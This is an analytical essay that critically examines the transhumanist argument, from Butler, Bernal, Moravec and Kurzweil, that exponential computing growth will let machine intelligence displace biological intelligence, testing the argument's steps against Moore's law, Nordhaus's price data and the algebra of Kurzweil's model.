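# Will machine intelligence replace biological intelligence? The transhumanist argument from computing growth

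## The claim and the steps it depends on

Some transhumanists argue that the exponential growth of computing will make machines the main form of intelligence on Earth, and later beyond it. The best-known advocates are the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil (2001) made the strongest version of the claim in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He wrote that once a species develops computing, its machine intelligence takes only "a couple of centuries" to explode, fill nearly all the matter around it, and begin to expand outward at close to the speed of light. SpaceX's 2026 plan to put large amounts of computing in orbit is one sign that the idea is still current.

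Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to move beyond the limits of human biology, for instance by stopping ageing or improving memory and reasoning. Max More and Natasha Vita-More (2013), in *The Transhumanist Reader*, trace it to Enlightenment humanism and date its first fully developed version to 1990. A person can hold this view without any opinion about the future price of computers, so the argument from computing growth needs its own support.

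### Moore's law and the arithmetic of doubling

That support usually begins with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The original version was narrower and concerned the cost per component. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, noted that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but larger circuits also fail more often in manufacture. At any given date, therefore, components are cheapest at a particular number per chip. In 1965 that number was about 50, and it had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which implied 65,000 components by 1975.

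The industry kept to the curve for ten years. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, then separated the 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its causes. He credited larger chips with a factor of about 20 and finer lines with a factor of about 32, or 640 together, which left a factor of about 100 to explain. He attributed the rest to "circuit and device cleverness", which largely meant filling space that earlier designs had wasted on isolation and wiring. Little of that space remained, enough for perhaps another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. The Computer History Museum's page *1965* also attributes the slower forecast to the inclusion of more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips, in his newer data.

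The smooth line on the graph was the product of three separate processes, and one of them was running out. Moore also extended his line by ten years at a time, while the transhumanist argument extends a similar line by a hundred or two hundred years.

A quantity that starts at Q and doubles every T grows to Q × 2^(t/T) after time t. The last column below applies this formula to a gram of matter.

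| Doublings | Growth factor | Time, at one doubling every two years | What one gram would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 years | about 1 kilogram |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10^15 | 100 years | about 1.1 billion tonnes |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 200 years | about 210 times the mass of the Earth |

The column shows that no physical stock can double a hundred times on one planet, so nearly all of the growth would have to come from better use of matter and energy, or from leaving the planet. Nobody proposes that chips will multiply by weight, and Moore's doublings came mostly from fitting more into a given area. Kurzweil tells the old story of the inventor of chess, who asks for one grain of rice on the first square and twice as many on each square after it. Sixty-three doublings bring the total to 18 million trillion grains. By his count in 2001, computers had doubled in performance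 slightly more than 32 times since the Second World War, which put them about halfway across the board.

Kurzweil also thinks that the growth is double exponential, which means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. He found that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by its end. A quantity that doubles every two years doubles 50 times in a century. If the doubling time starts at two years and halves every forty, the quantity doubles about 134 times. In both cases it stays finite at every date.

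In mathematics, a "singularity" is a point where a function goes to infinity. In this debate it means a predicted period when machines drive change faster than unaided people can follow. John von Neumann used the word in roughly this sense in the 1950s, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised it, but it has never had one agreed meaning. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), a published exchange, More distinguishes three. The first is a horizon past which nobody can usefully predict anything. The second, which he associates with Moravec, is a runaway of self-improving AI in which humans have "no guaranteed place". The third, which he prefers, is a surge of fast but continuous change, with different people at different stages of it. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity had arrived, nearly two decades before Kurzweil's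 date of 2045, so the two men can hardly have meant the same event.

### Five steps

Between a doubling chip and a galaxy full of machines lie five distinct claims.

1. Computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Records of price and speed bear on this, and physics sets an outer limit.
2. Machines reach and then pass the computing power of brains. Here the argument needs a figure for the brain, which neuroscientists can give only roughly. Fast growth makes the roughness cheap: an error of a factor of 1,000 shifts the date by ten doublings, or about twenty years at Moore's later rate.
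3. That power yields intelligence. The relevant evidence is what AI systems can do, along with the record of people who forecast it from hardware.
4. Machine intelligence displaces biological intelligence on Earth. This is mostly a matter of economics and politics: what human work is worth, who owns the machines, and who controls them.
5. Machine intelligence spreads through space. Physicists can work out what travel and energy would allow, and astronomers can look for signs that it has already happened somewhere else.

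Each claim depends on the ones before it, so the whole argument is less likely to be true than any single step. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a one in three chance. The kind of evidence available also differs between steps. More than a century of data on machines and prices bears on the cost of computing, but nobody has yet observed an intelligent species engineer its own replacement.

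Readers most easily go wrong when they move from computing power to displacement. Kurzweil reasons that machine intelligence must eventually dominate because it is growing at a double exponential rate, while biological intelligence is practically at a standstill. If both premises hold, machines will perform most of the computation on Earth. But growth rates cannot show whether machines will also perform it better than people, or whether people will then be displaced.

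### Dominance, replacement and merger

"Displaces" can also mean several things. Machine-dominated intelligence means that machines do most of the thinking, whether or not people survive. Replacement is a stronger claim, that biological minds disappear or lose any real influence over events. In a merger, people join their minds to machines, so neither side replaces the other.

Kurzweil predicts that machine intelligence will become dominant by merging with humans. He expects most of civilisation's intelligence to be nonbiological, but adds that this "does not imply the end of biological intelligence". Some people would have brain implants, some minds would run as copies of scanned brains, and by the second half of this century there would be no clear line between human and machine. To people who stay unenhanced, the superhuman intelligences would look like servants, though serving them would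 take up only a trivial part of those intelligences' capacity for thought. In the exchange with More, he asks for the term "post biological" in place of "post human", because he regards the successors as still human.

His own arithmetic casts doubt on this. If the biological part of a merged mind stays fixed while the machine part, equal to it at the start, doubles fifty times, the biological share falls to about one part in 10^15. Only a view about personal identity seems to separate such a merger from replacement. More and Vita-More report that most transhumanists accept some form of functionalism, the theory that a mind consists in what a system does, not what it is made of. On that theory, a person could survive the loss of every neuron, but a reader who rejects it will see the same events as a slow extinction.

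### From Butler to Kurzweil

The idea is much older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, asked what sort of creature would succeed man as master of the Earth, and answered that people were building it themselves. He based this on the observation that machinery had gone from the lever to the great steamship in very little time while plants and animals had barely changed, not on a growth curve. Butler expected machines to dominate people but not replace them. People would live with machines as horses and dogs live with us, and would be treated rather well because the machines would need them to make repairs and build new machines. Butler was at least half joking, and he ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, adding that if this was no longer possible, our servitude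 had already begun.

The British crystallographer J. D. Bernal introduced the idea of merger in 1929, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*. He imagined surgeons first placing a living brain in a rigid cylinder, with an artificial blood supply, senses and limbs. Later, they would connect brains to one another, and the compound minds would outlive their members because each ageing brain could pass its memories to the common stock. Eventually synthetic parts would replace the brain cells too, and the heritage of biological humanity would "dwindle, and in the end disappear effectively". This has the same result as replacement, although machines never displace people along the way. Bernal thought that space would hasten the process, since a being with no organic material could do without air and warmth. He gave the scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance", and supposed that perhaps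 a tenth of humanity would take part. The rest might keep the Earth, as the contented inhabitants of a "human zoo". He also allowed that the altered beings might instead reduce the numbers of the unaltered.

In 1965, the year of Moore's article, the statistician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". If he is right, progress will at some point stop depending on the number and ability of human engineers.

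All five steps appear together in an early essay by Hans Moravec, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978). Moravec noted that the cost of computing had fallen tenfold every five years since the 1950s, and estimated that a typical computer was a million times less powerful than a brain. He expected the right programs to follow the hardware, because evolution had produced fair intelligence several times, in octopuses, birds and mammals, so it could not be wildly improbable. He argued that human-level machines would cost less to make and maintain than people, and that no society could safely refuse them, since it would lose out to a rival that did not. Robots would also not need air or warmth around them, so self-reproducing factories could multiply in the asteroid belt. He concluded that "our intellectual, but not genetic, progeny will inherit the universe."

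This is replacement, and Moravec asked whether people should not rejoice at it, as parents do when their culture outlives them. He also offered an alternative for people who want to be part of that future themselves. A robot surgeon models a clump of about a hundred neurons on a computer. The patient, fully awake, presses a button to switch between the clump and the model. If nothing feels different, the surgeon removes the clump and moves to the next. Eventually the whole mind runs on the machine, where it can think a thousand times faster, copy itself and trade memories with others. Moravec acknowledged that after enough trading, "the very concept of you will become fuzzy".

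In a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge made the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the defining event and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come through AI, computer networks that "wake up", or ever closer links between people and computers, so his version of the argument fits replacement and merger equally well. Kurzweil then extended the argument from chips to technology in general with his law of accelerating returns, which holds that technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he takes this law to show that the singularity is inevitable, not just likely.

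What these writers expect is separate from what they want. Butler and Moravec both expected machines to become dominant, but Butler called for war against them, while Moravec was fairly cheerful about it. Kurzweil is the most enthusiastic. He calls the singularity the goal of our civilisation, and when an interviewer asked about the purpose of intelligence in *The technology of universal intelligence* (Kurzweil, 2003), he replied that filling our part of the universe with it might be "an end in itself". He insists that his forecast rests on the economic value of each small improvement in machines, not on this hope. That economic claim is the right one to test, because neither his enthusiasm nor a reader's dismay is evidence about whether the forecast is correct.

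Many transhumanists predict neither replacement nor merger. More and Vita-More say it is a common misconception that transhumanism makes forecasts. They write that "No specific predictions" are essential to it, and that supporters disagree about how fast change will come, what shape it will take and how dangerous it will be. Some care mainly about ageing, while others think AI could end the human race and want to prevent that. More considers a surge into a posthuman era highly likely, but he told Kurzweil that history since the Enlightenment had made him wary of every argument that something is inevitable. He thought a pandemic weapon or a cultural revolt could stop the process, and that slow-moving parts of society could hold back the fast ones. Kurzweil answered that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely affected the underlying trends.

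## How Moravec and Kurzweil argue from computing trends

Moravec and Kurzweil both reason from the falling price of computing. Moravec used it to explain why AI had disappointed people for decades and to estimate when that would change. Kurzweil treats it as one case of a law that covers all technology, which lets him extrapolate the trend much further.

### Moravec: AI follows affordable hardware

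Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI programs improve about as fast as the computers available to AI researchers. His evidence came mostly from robot vision, his own field, and he measured computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. A 1 MIPS computer could track a white line in live video. At 10 MIPS, programs could follow more complicated grey patches, and at 100 MIPS they could follow a road. He saw similar steps in programs that read printed text. At around 10 MIPS, these relied on hand-made detectors for the parts of letters, and above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

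To many AI researchers, human-level machines seemed centuries away, because after fifty years of work computers had barely matched insects. Moravec replied that the computers in AI laboratories had hardly become faster for thirty of those years. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers used nearly all of their share of the gain to get cheaper and more numerous machines.

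| Period | Typical computer in AI research | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | comparable to a 1998 supercomputer | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | about $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

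Moravec blamed the earlier stagnation in AI programs' computing power on tight budgets, the growing number of research groups, and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough. By 1990, computers were cheap enough that researchers had no reason to buy cheaper ones, so further gains went into speed. AI programs had 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, and he credited this increase with the progress in speech recognition, translation and driving that followed.

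Computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines throughout the freeze because winning programs brought good publicity. Chess programs improved steadily from atrocious play in the late 1950s to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec attributed this to a few good ideas and especially to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. Chess is a suggestive but imperfect comparison because, as he noted, its prestige attracted talented programmers as well as fast computers.

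Moravec estimated the human brain's computing power at about 100 million MIPS by scaling up from the retina. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, but he thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. He expected human-like machines to make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. In his list of 150 machines, the computing power a given sum could buy rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, and in the late 1990s it seemed to be doubling every year. He concluded that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

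The forecast did not depend on annual doubling continuing. Going from 500 MIPS in 1998 to 100 million MIPS takes fewer than 18 doublings. That point would come around 2016 with a doubling every year, 2024 with one every eighteen months, and 2033 with one every two years. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, reports that in 2009 Moravec thought cost reductions had slowed since 1990 and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. Grace knew of no evidence for such a slowdown.

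Moravec also had an answer for engineers who expected miniaturisation to stop. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, many engineers warned that chips would soon overheat and that light could not draw much finer lines. They also warned about the impurity atoms that manufacturers add to define each component. Each component would soon contain so few of these atoms that random variation in their number would put most components out of specification. Manufacturers overcame each problem, often with methods that research laboratories had developed years earlier, and progress sped up. Moravec thought that similar warnings in 1996 would prove equally wrong. If ordinary transistors did falter, he expected components based on quantum interference, which work better as they shrink, to begin taking over within about ten years. He was right that the industry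 would get past the warnings, but it did so by improving the silicon transistor, and quantum interference components did not take over.

### Hanson's objection

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) found a gap in Moravec's central argument by asking whose computer determines how fast AI progresses. If it is the typical researcher's, giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else should speed up AI. If it is the fastest machine available to any AI researcher, Moravec had to show that this machine also got no faster between 1960 and 1990, but his figures covered only typical machines.

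Hanson also questioned the examples of vision, speech and chess. Many AI researchers had avoided these problems because they thought computing speed was the limit there. They had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, and in those fields a faster computer might not help much.

Moravec replied that AI laboratories could never have afforded a serious supercomputer, even if they had all pooled their funds. The special-purpose machines some laboratories had were awkward to use. When he tried to run a robot program on one with 4,096 processors, he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while his desktop computer did 20. Moving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have given each of them 100 times the power, putting them about seven years ahead, but he guessed that the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson answered that by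 Moravec's own logic this would still have been a gain, because the remaining researchers would each have had ten times as much computing as before.

Moravec then conceded that if somebody gave a few researchers an extreme amount of computing, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". He illustrated this with a model in which 1,000 researchers each cost $100,000 a year and each use a computer that also costs $100,000 a year. The computer does 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year, so the computers reach the target in year 20. Firing half the researchers to double the computing for the rest brings the date forward by one year. Firing all but ten and giving each of them a $10 million machine brings it forward by six.

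Spending more money therefore can't easily match the gains from an exponential trend, and Moravec said he was happy to work patiently towards AI around 2020 without campaigning for a crash programme. But he doubted that ten people could do in 14 years the trial and error that 1,000 people would do in 20, because many contributions depend on luck and a larger group has more chances to get lucky.

Hanson regarded this as only the start of a model. To complete it, Moravec needed what economists call a production function, which in this case would show how quickly research succeeds given the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. Without one, strange conclusions follow. For example, if researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all AI research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

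Another commentator, Wlodzislaw Duch, objected that speed was only one necessary condition, and that the "fifth generation" AI project had promised enormous numbers of logical inferences per second and achieved little. Moravec answered that a human brain is only about a thousand times larger than a mouse's, yet nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence. Early AI researchers, he said, had worked with a hundred-millionfold shortfall in computing power. This is a good argument that human-level intelligence requires large computers, but it does not show that they are sufficient.

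The exchange leaves Moravec with a weaker claim than his original one. If AI depends on both people and computers, the arrival of cheap human-level hardware removes one obstacle on a roughly predictable date. AI could still come later, because researchers have other problems to solve, or earlier, if somebody pays for expensive machines before they become cheap. Moravec thought AI's prospects looked too doubtful in 1998 for anyone to do this, but he allowed that Microsoft or another company might one day give its researchers far more computing, as several companies later did.

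### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil made a more general argument from a similar graph. In his 2001 essay he plotted 49 famous calculators and computers by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his points curved upwards, which he took as evidence that the growth is double exponential.

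Kurzweil sorts the 49 machines into five paradigms, his term for ways of building computers. The earliest machines are electromechanical calculators, such as those used for the 1890 American census. Relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits followed. In his account, each paradigm follows an S-curve, with growth that starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off as the method approaches its limit. Engineers then move to a new paradigm, and growth continues. He therefore treats the long curve as a series of S-curves, with Moore's law describing only the most recent one, for integrated circuits.

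Kurzweil could predict the end of Moore's law without giving up his forecast because he expected another paradigm to replace it. He thought Moore's law would end no later than 2019, when transistor features would be just a few atoms wide, and that a sixth paradigm would be ready by then. He considered it obvious that this would be three-dimensional computing. Chips in 2001 were flat, while the brain packs its connections into a volume. He pointed to carbon nanotubes, which already worked in laboratories, and estimated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain. Other candidates were optical, DNA and quantum computing.

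Kurzweil explains the chain by the law of accelerating returns, which involves two feedback loops. In the first, each generation of tools helps produce the next, as when engineers design new chips on existing computers. In the second, people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself grows. He regards biological evolution as an earlier stage of the same process. The first cells took billions of years to develop, the major changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands.

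Critics usually object that exponential growth uses up its resources, as when rabbits in a new country multiply until they run short of food. Kurzweil answers that an evolutionary process has two "relatively unbounded" resources. One is the growing stock of methods from earlier stages. The other is the variety of the surroundings, which for technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy ultimately limit computing, but says this will become an issue only within a couple of centuries.

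Kurzweil applies his law of accelerating returns far beyond computers, and even infers from it that we are probably alone in the universe. He estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. At that pace, the twenty-first century would contain almost 15,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He puts the figure at about 20,000 because he thinks the doubling is itself speeding up. Nobody can check this number, because technical progress in general has no unit of measurement. The strength of the case depends largely on computing speed per dollar, which can be measured.

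### The model and its algebra

Kurzweil supports the law with a small mathematical model. V is computing power per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. He makes two assumptions:

V = C1 × W

W = C2 × ∫V dt, from time 0 to t

In these equations, computer power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computer power. Together they give dW/dt = C1 × C2 × W, where W is knowledge. The solution is an exponential, W = W0 × e^(C1 × C2 × t), where W0 is the knowledge at the start. Kurzweil's version leaves out W0, and without it the only solution is that knowledge stays at zero, but this is easy to fix.

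An ordinary exponential does not match his upward-curving data, so he adds spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially at its own rate. Writing that rate as k, we have N = e^(kt) in suitable units. Knowledge now grows in proportion to N × V. From this he obtains:

V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t)

He calls this a double exponential, but it is not one. Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²), which is an exponential of t squared. The growth rate in such a formula rises by the same *amount* every year. His assumptions actually lead to dW/dt = C1 × C2 × e^(kt) × W, and the solution to that is:

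W = W0 × exp[(C1 × C2 / k) × (e^(kt) − 1)]

This is a true double exponential, in which the growth rate rises by the same *percentage* every year. The assumptions therefore imply the conclusion, but not the formula he wrote down.

Suppose that computing doubled once every three years in 1930 and once a year in 2000. Those figures are consistent with a growth rate that rises by the same amount each year, and also with one that rises by the same percentage. The twenty-first century brings about 148 doublings if the rate keeps rising by the same amount, but about 242 if it keeps rising by the same percentage. Computers end up more than 10^28 times better in the second case than in the first.

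Kurzweil solved the equation correctly in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He also considers the case where knowledge grows faster than in proportion to itself, for example if dW/dt = W². Knowledge then becomes infinite at a finite date. He rejects this version because he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential fits the trends.

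### The fitted formula and its dates

The dates come from a curve that Kurzweil fitted to his twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The exponent for 1900 is 6 − 11, or −5, so $1,000 bought about one calculation every 28 hours. The exponent for 2000 is 20.4 − 11, or 9.4, which is about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The growth rate increases by a factor of 20.40/6.00, or 3.4, every century, so the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023.

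Kurzweil estimated that one human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and that all human brains together perform ten billion times as many. Under the formula, computing power equal to one brain costs $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037. Computing power equal to all human brains costs $1,000 around 2049 and one cent around 2059. The formula has no upper limit, so it yields about 10^58 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2100, a year for which Kurzweil gives no figure.

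The later dates depend mostly on the acceleration. The following table compares the formula's dates with those for a constant doubling time, starting both from the formula's value for 2000.

| Doubling time after 2000 | One brain for $1,000 | All human brains for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks as in Kurzweil's formula | 2023 | 2049 |
| Stays at about 14 months | 2028 | 2068 |
| Stays at 2 years | 2046 | 2112 |
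| Stays at 3 years | 2069 | 2168 |

The slower doubling times in the table are realistic possibilities. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives a doubling time of 2.1 years for the performance per dollar of graphics chips used in machine learning. The economist Arnold Kling, summarising a critique of Moore's law by Ilkka Tuomi, gives a figure closer to three years and notes that the difference matters a great deal for forecasts as long as Kurzweil's.

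The acceleration also explains why Kurzweil worries so little about errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power. He calculates that an underestimate by a factor of a thousand would cause a delay of only about 9 years. The delay would be 17 years for a factor of a million and about 24 for a billion. With a constant doubling time of two years, the same errors would cause delays of roughly 20, 40 and 60 years.

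Some independent evidence supports the upward curve. Anders Sandberg, in his comments on Moravec's paper, fitted Moravec's longer list of machines and found growth faster than exponential, though not the hyperbolic kind that reaches infinity at a finite date. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology*, examined six long historical series and also found faster-than-exponential growth. So the acceleration in the historical record is probably real, but a good fit to the twentieth century cannot show whether it will continue.

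Kurzweil's curve is harder to check because it changes units in 2000. From that year on, he counts the simple calculations needed to simulate neural connections, which he takes to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculations. He equates this factor with about six years of progress. Conventional computers should therefore reach his forecast speeds about six years late, even if he is right about everything else.

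### Which assumptions carry the argument

In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate of computing is proportional to spending on computers. The fitted formula raises that growth rate 3.4-fold over the twentieth century, so on his assumptions spending should also have risen 3.4-fold, or about 1.2% a year. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* puts spending on computation at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. Growth of 1.2% a year would therefore imply an absurd figure for 1900, about $280 billion a year spent on calculating machines.

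Actual spending must have grown far faster than that, and the growth rate of computing did not keep up. The simplest explanation is that each extra dollar bought less new knowledge than the one before, but Kurzweil's model leaves out these diminishing returns. His formula is therefore a curve with three adjustable numbers that happens to have the same shape as the model's solution, and its fit to the data does little to confirm the model's mechanism.

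The argument also depends on knowledge growing at a rate exactly proportional to its current level. A more general equation for knowledge, W, is dW/dt = c × W^a. When a is 1, growth is exponential. When a is greater than 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, a case Kurzweil examined and rejected. He did not examine values below 1, where each discovery makes the next one harder to find. If a is one half, knowledge grows only as the square of time, and every doubling takes longer than the last. Kurzweil considers his assumption conservative because separate inventions multiply each other's effects. But *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay on his predictions, points out that easy steps usually come first, so capability has to accumulate faster than the difficulties do.

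The historical record supports Kurzweil, because a century of exponential growth is hard to reconcile with strongly diminishing returns. But inputs also rose over that period, and spending on computers cannot outgrow the whole economy indefinitely. If spending levelled off, his equations would give ordinary exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time, instead of double exponential growth.

The model also assumes that computers alone, without people, produce the knowledge of how to build better computers. This may become true if machines take over research, but it was plainly false when Moravec's curve began. Computing became a thousand times cheaper between 1900 and 1940, while human engineers designed mechanical calculators with little computational help.

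### Whether another paradigm must follow

Kurzweil bases his argument for growth beyond Moore's law on four changes of paradigm, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Four successes are limited evidence. If all we know is that a process has worked n times out of n, a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) for the chance that it works the next m times. After four successes, the chance of a fifth is about 83%. At the twentieth century's rate of roughly four changes per century, growth for another two hundred years needs about eight more, and the chance of eight in a row is about 38%. Anyone who knows some physics can make a better estimate, but the calculation shows that evidence which strongly supports one more change can be weak support for two more centuries of growth.

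Kurzweil would reply that the successes were not luck, because competition drives companies to find a successor. Moravec similarly wrote that where there is enough financial incentive, "there is a way". Incentives lead companies to fund the search, but they cannot ensure that a successor exists. For example, a graph of the fastest way to travel, drawn in the 1950s, would have shown railways overtaking horses, aeroplanes overtaking railways, and jets overtaking propellers. Demand for speed continued, but as *Halfway to the Singularity* notes, the fastest mode of transport has hardly changed in speed for 70 years.

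Tuomi concluded in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that semiconductors had advanced under very special economic conditions. If so, the smooth curve of computing growth partly reflects those conditions and would not necessarily continue without them.

Events since 2001 have tested the succession argument only indirectly. The last machine in Kurzweil's updated series, a Google chip from 2023, is still a silicon integrated circuit, and nanotubes have not replaced this technology. Performance per dollar has kept growing because engineers have improved silicon circuits more than he expected, partly by designing chips specifically for neural networks. This supports forecasts of continued growth, but it does not add a fifth case to the four on which the succession argument relies.

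Even if a new computing paradigm always replaces the old one, the predicted dates could be wrong. They depend on the new paradigm arriving on time and then improving at least as fast as the old one. If it came twenty years late, the broad claim that machines will overtake brains in computing power could still be true, but a forecast for 2049 would be wrong.

### What the 2024 book keeps and changes

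In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still holds to the law of accelerating returns and still expects new technologies to take over when transistors reach their physical limits. He also still gives 2029 as the date for an AI that passes a demanding Turing test, in which it must converse by text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person, and 2045 as the date for the singularity.

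Kurzweil's description of the curve has changed. In 2001 he stressed that the points on a logarithmic graph did not form a straight line. His new graph runs from 1939 to 2023, and he describes its long-term trend as "a roughly straight line", which indicates ordinary exponential growth. He reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, and that price-performance doubles about every sixteen months. His old formula would have produced growth of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, roughly twenty times the growth he reports.

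The new figures still allow for some acceleration. Kurzweil also writes that a dollar buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing as it did in 1959. Together with the 11,200-fold gain since 2005, this implies an average doubling time of about 20 months before 2005 and 16 months since. But 16 months is longer than the one year he reported in 2001, and under the formula the doubling time should have kept getting shorter.

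*Halfway to the Singularity* reports that, by Kurzweil's own data, $1,000 of computing in 2023 fell two orders of magnitude short of the 10^16 calculations per second he had predicted. It adds that his new book avoids quantified forecasts of this kind, which had been central to his date of 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces that date largely to an extrapolation of hardware, combined with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to transform society. In 2005 Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, so that each year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He did not explain why the threshold should be a billion rather than a million or a trillion.

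If $1,000 bought 10^14 calculations per second in 2023 and this continues to double every sixteen months, it will buy 10^26 in about 2076. Kurzweil nevertheless writes that we have "kept on schedule". He now describes the singularity mainly as a merger, in which people connect their brains to computers in the cloud and expand their intelligence millions-fold. For the 2029 date he relies more on what AI systems can already do and on Metaculus, a forecasting site whose consensus forecast for human-level AI had moved from the 2040s or later to 2029 by May 2022. This evidence supports his near-term view of AI, but it does not replace the hardware calculation behind the 2045 date.

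## How fast computing has grown, and what it has cost

Kurzweil fitted his formula to 49 famous machines. The economist William Nordhaus assembled a larger record, with prices and speeds for 253 devices, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). His unit of speed is that of a person working by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. Between 1850 and 2006 the price of a calculation, adjusted for inflation, fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

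No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several tests into one index. He used addition time for the early devices, formulas combining speed and memory for mid-century computers, and standard suites of programs for recent ones. Errors could have accumulated where the tests were linked, so a colleague checked the index by timing a 1.7 gigahertz Dell computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The computer was about 470 billion times as fast as a person by those timings, compared with 410 billion on the index.

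Nearly all the fall in price came after 1944. Before then, the best machines worked only ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Even in 1946, at a contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion added fifty numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's most expert calculator operator in Japan needed 120. The table below converts Nordhaus's estimated rates for each decade into doubling times and compares them with Kurzweil's formula.

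| Period | Years for computing per dollar to double, Nordhaus | The same, Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | No clear trend | 4.1 in 1900, falling to 2.4 |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Nordhaus's doubling times lengthen for forty years and then drop by more than two thirds, whereas double exponential growth requires them to shrink steadily. Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear, and Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown between them. Growth did become faster over the century, as Kurzweil said, but two jumps are a poor basis for predicting smooth acceleration.

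The sources also disagree about the early years. Moravec found a thousandfold improvement between 1900 and 1940, while Nordhaus found almost none. Nordhaus warns of large errors before 1945, and some estimates of a machine's performance differ by a factor of three, but that is far too small to explain the disagreement. Nordhaus counted running costs as well as the price of the machine, which may explain part of it.

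### The end of rising clock speeds

Kurzweil published his formula during the fastest period of growth in this record. In 2001 he estimated that each doubling in the number of transistors quadrupled computing power, because the circuits also ran twice as fast. Within a few years, the gain from faster circuits had disappeared.

Dennard scaling let manufacturers fit more transistors on a chip and run them faster without creating a heat problem. A smaller transistor can work at a lower voltage and with less current. If voltage falls in step with size, a square millimetre of chip uses the same power however many transistors it holds. This scaling stopped working around 2004. Transistors leak current when their operating voltage falls too low, so voltage could not keep falling, and faster clocks began to produce more heat than a chip could shed.

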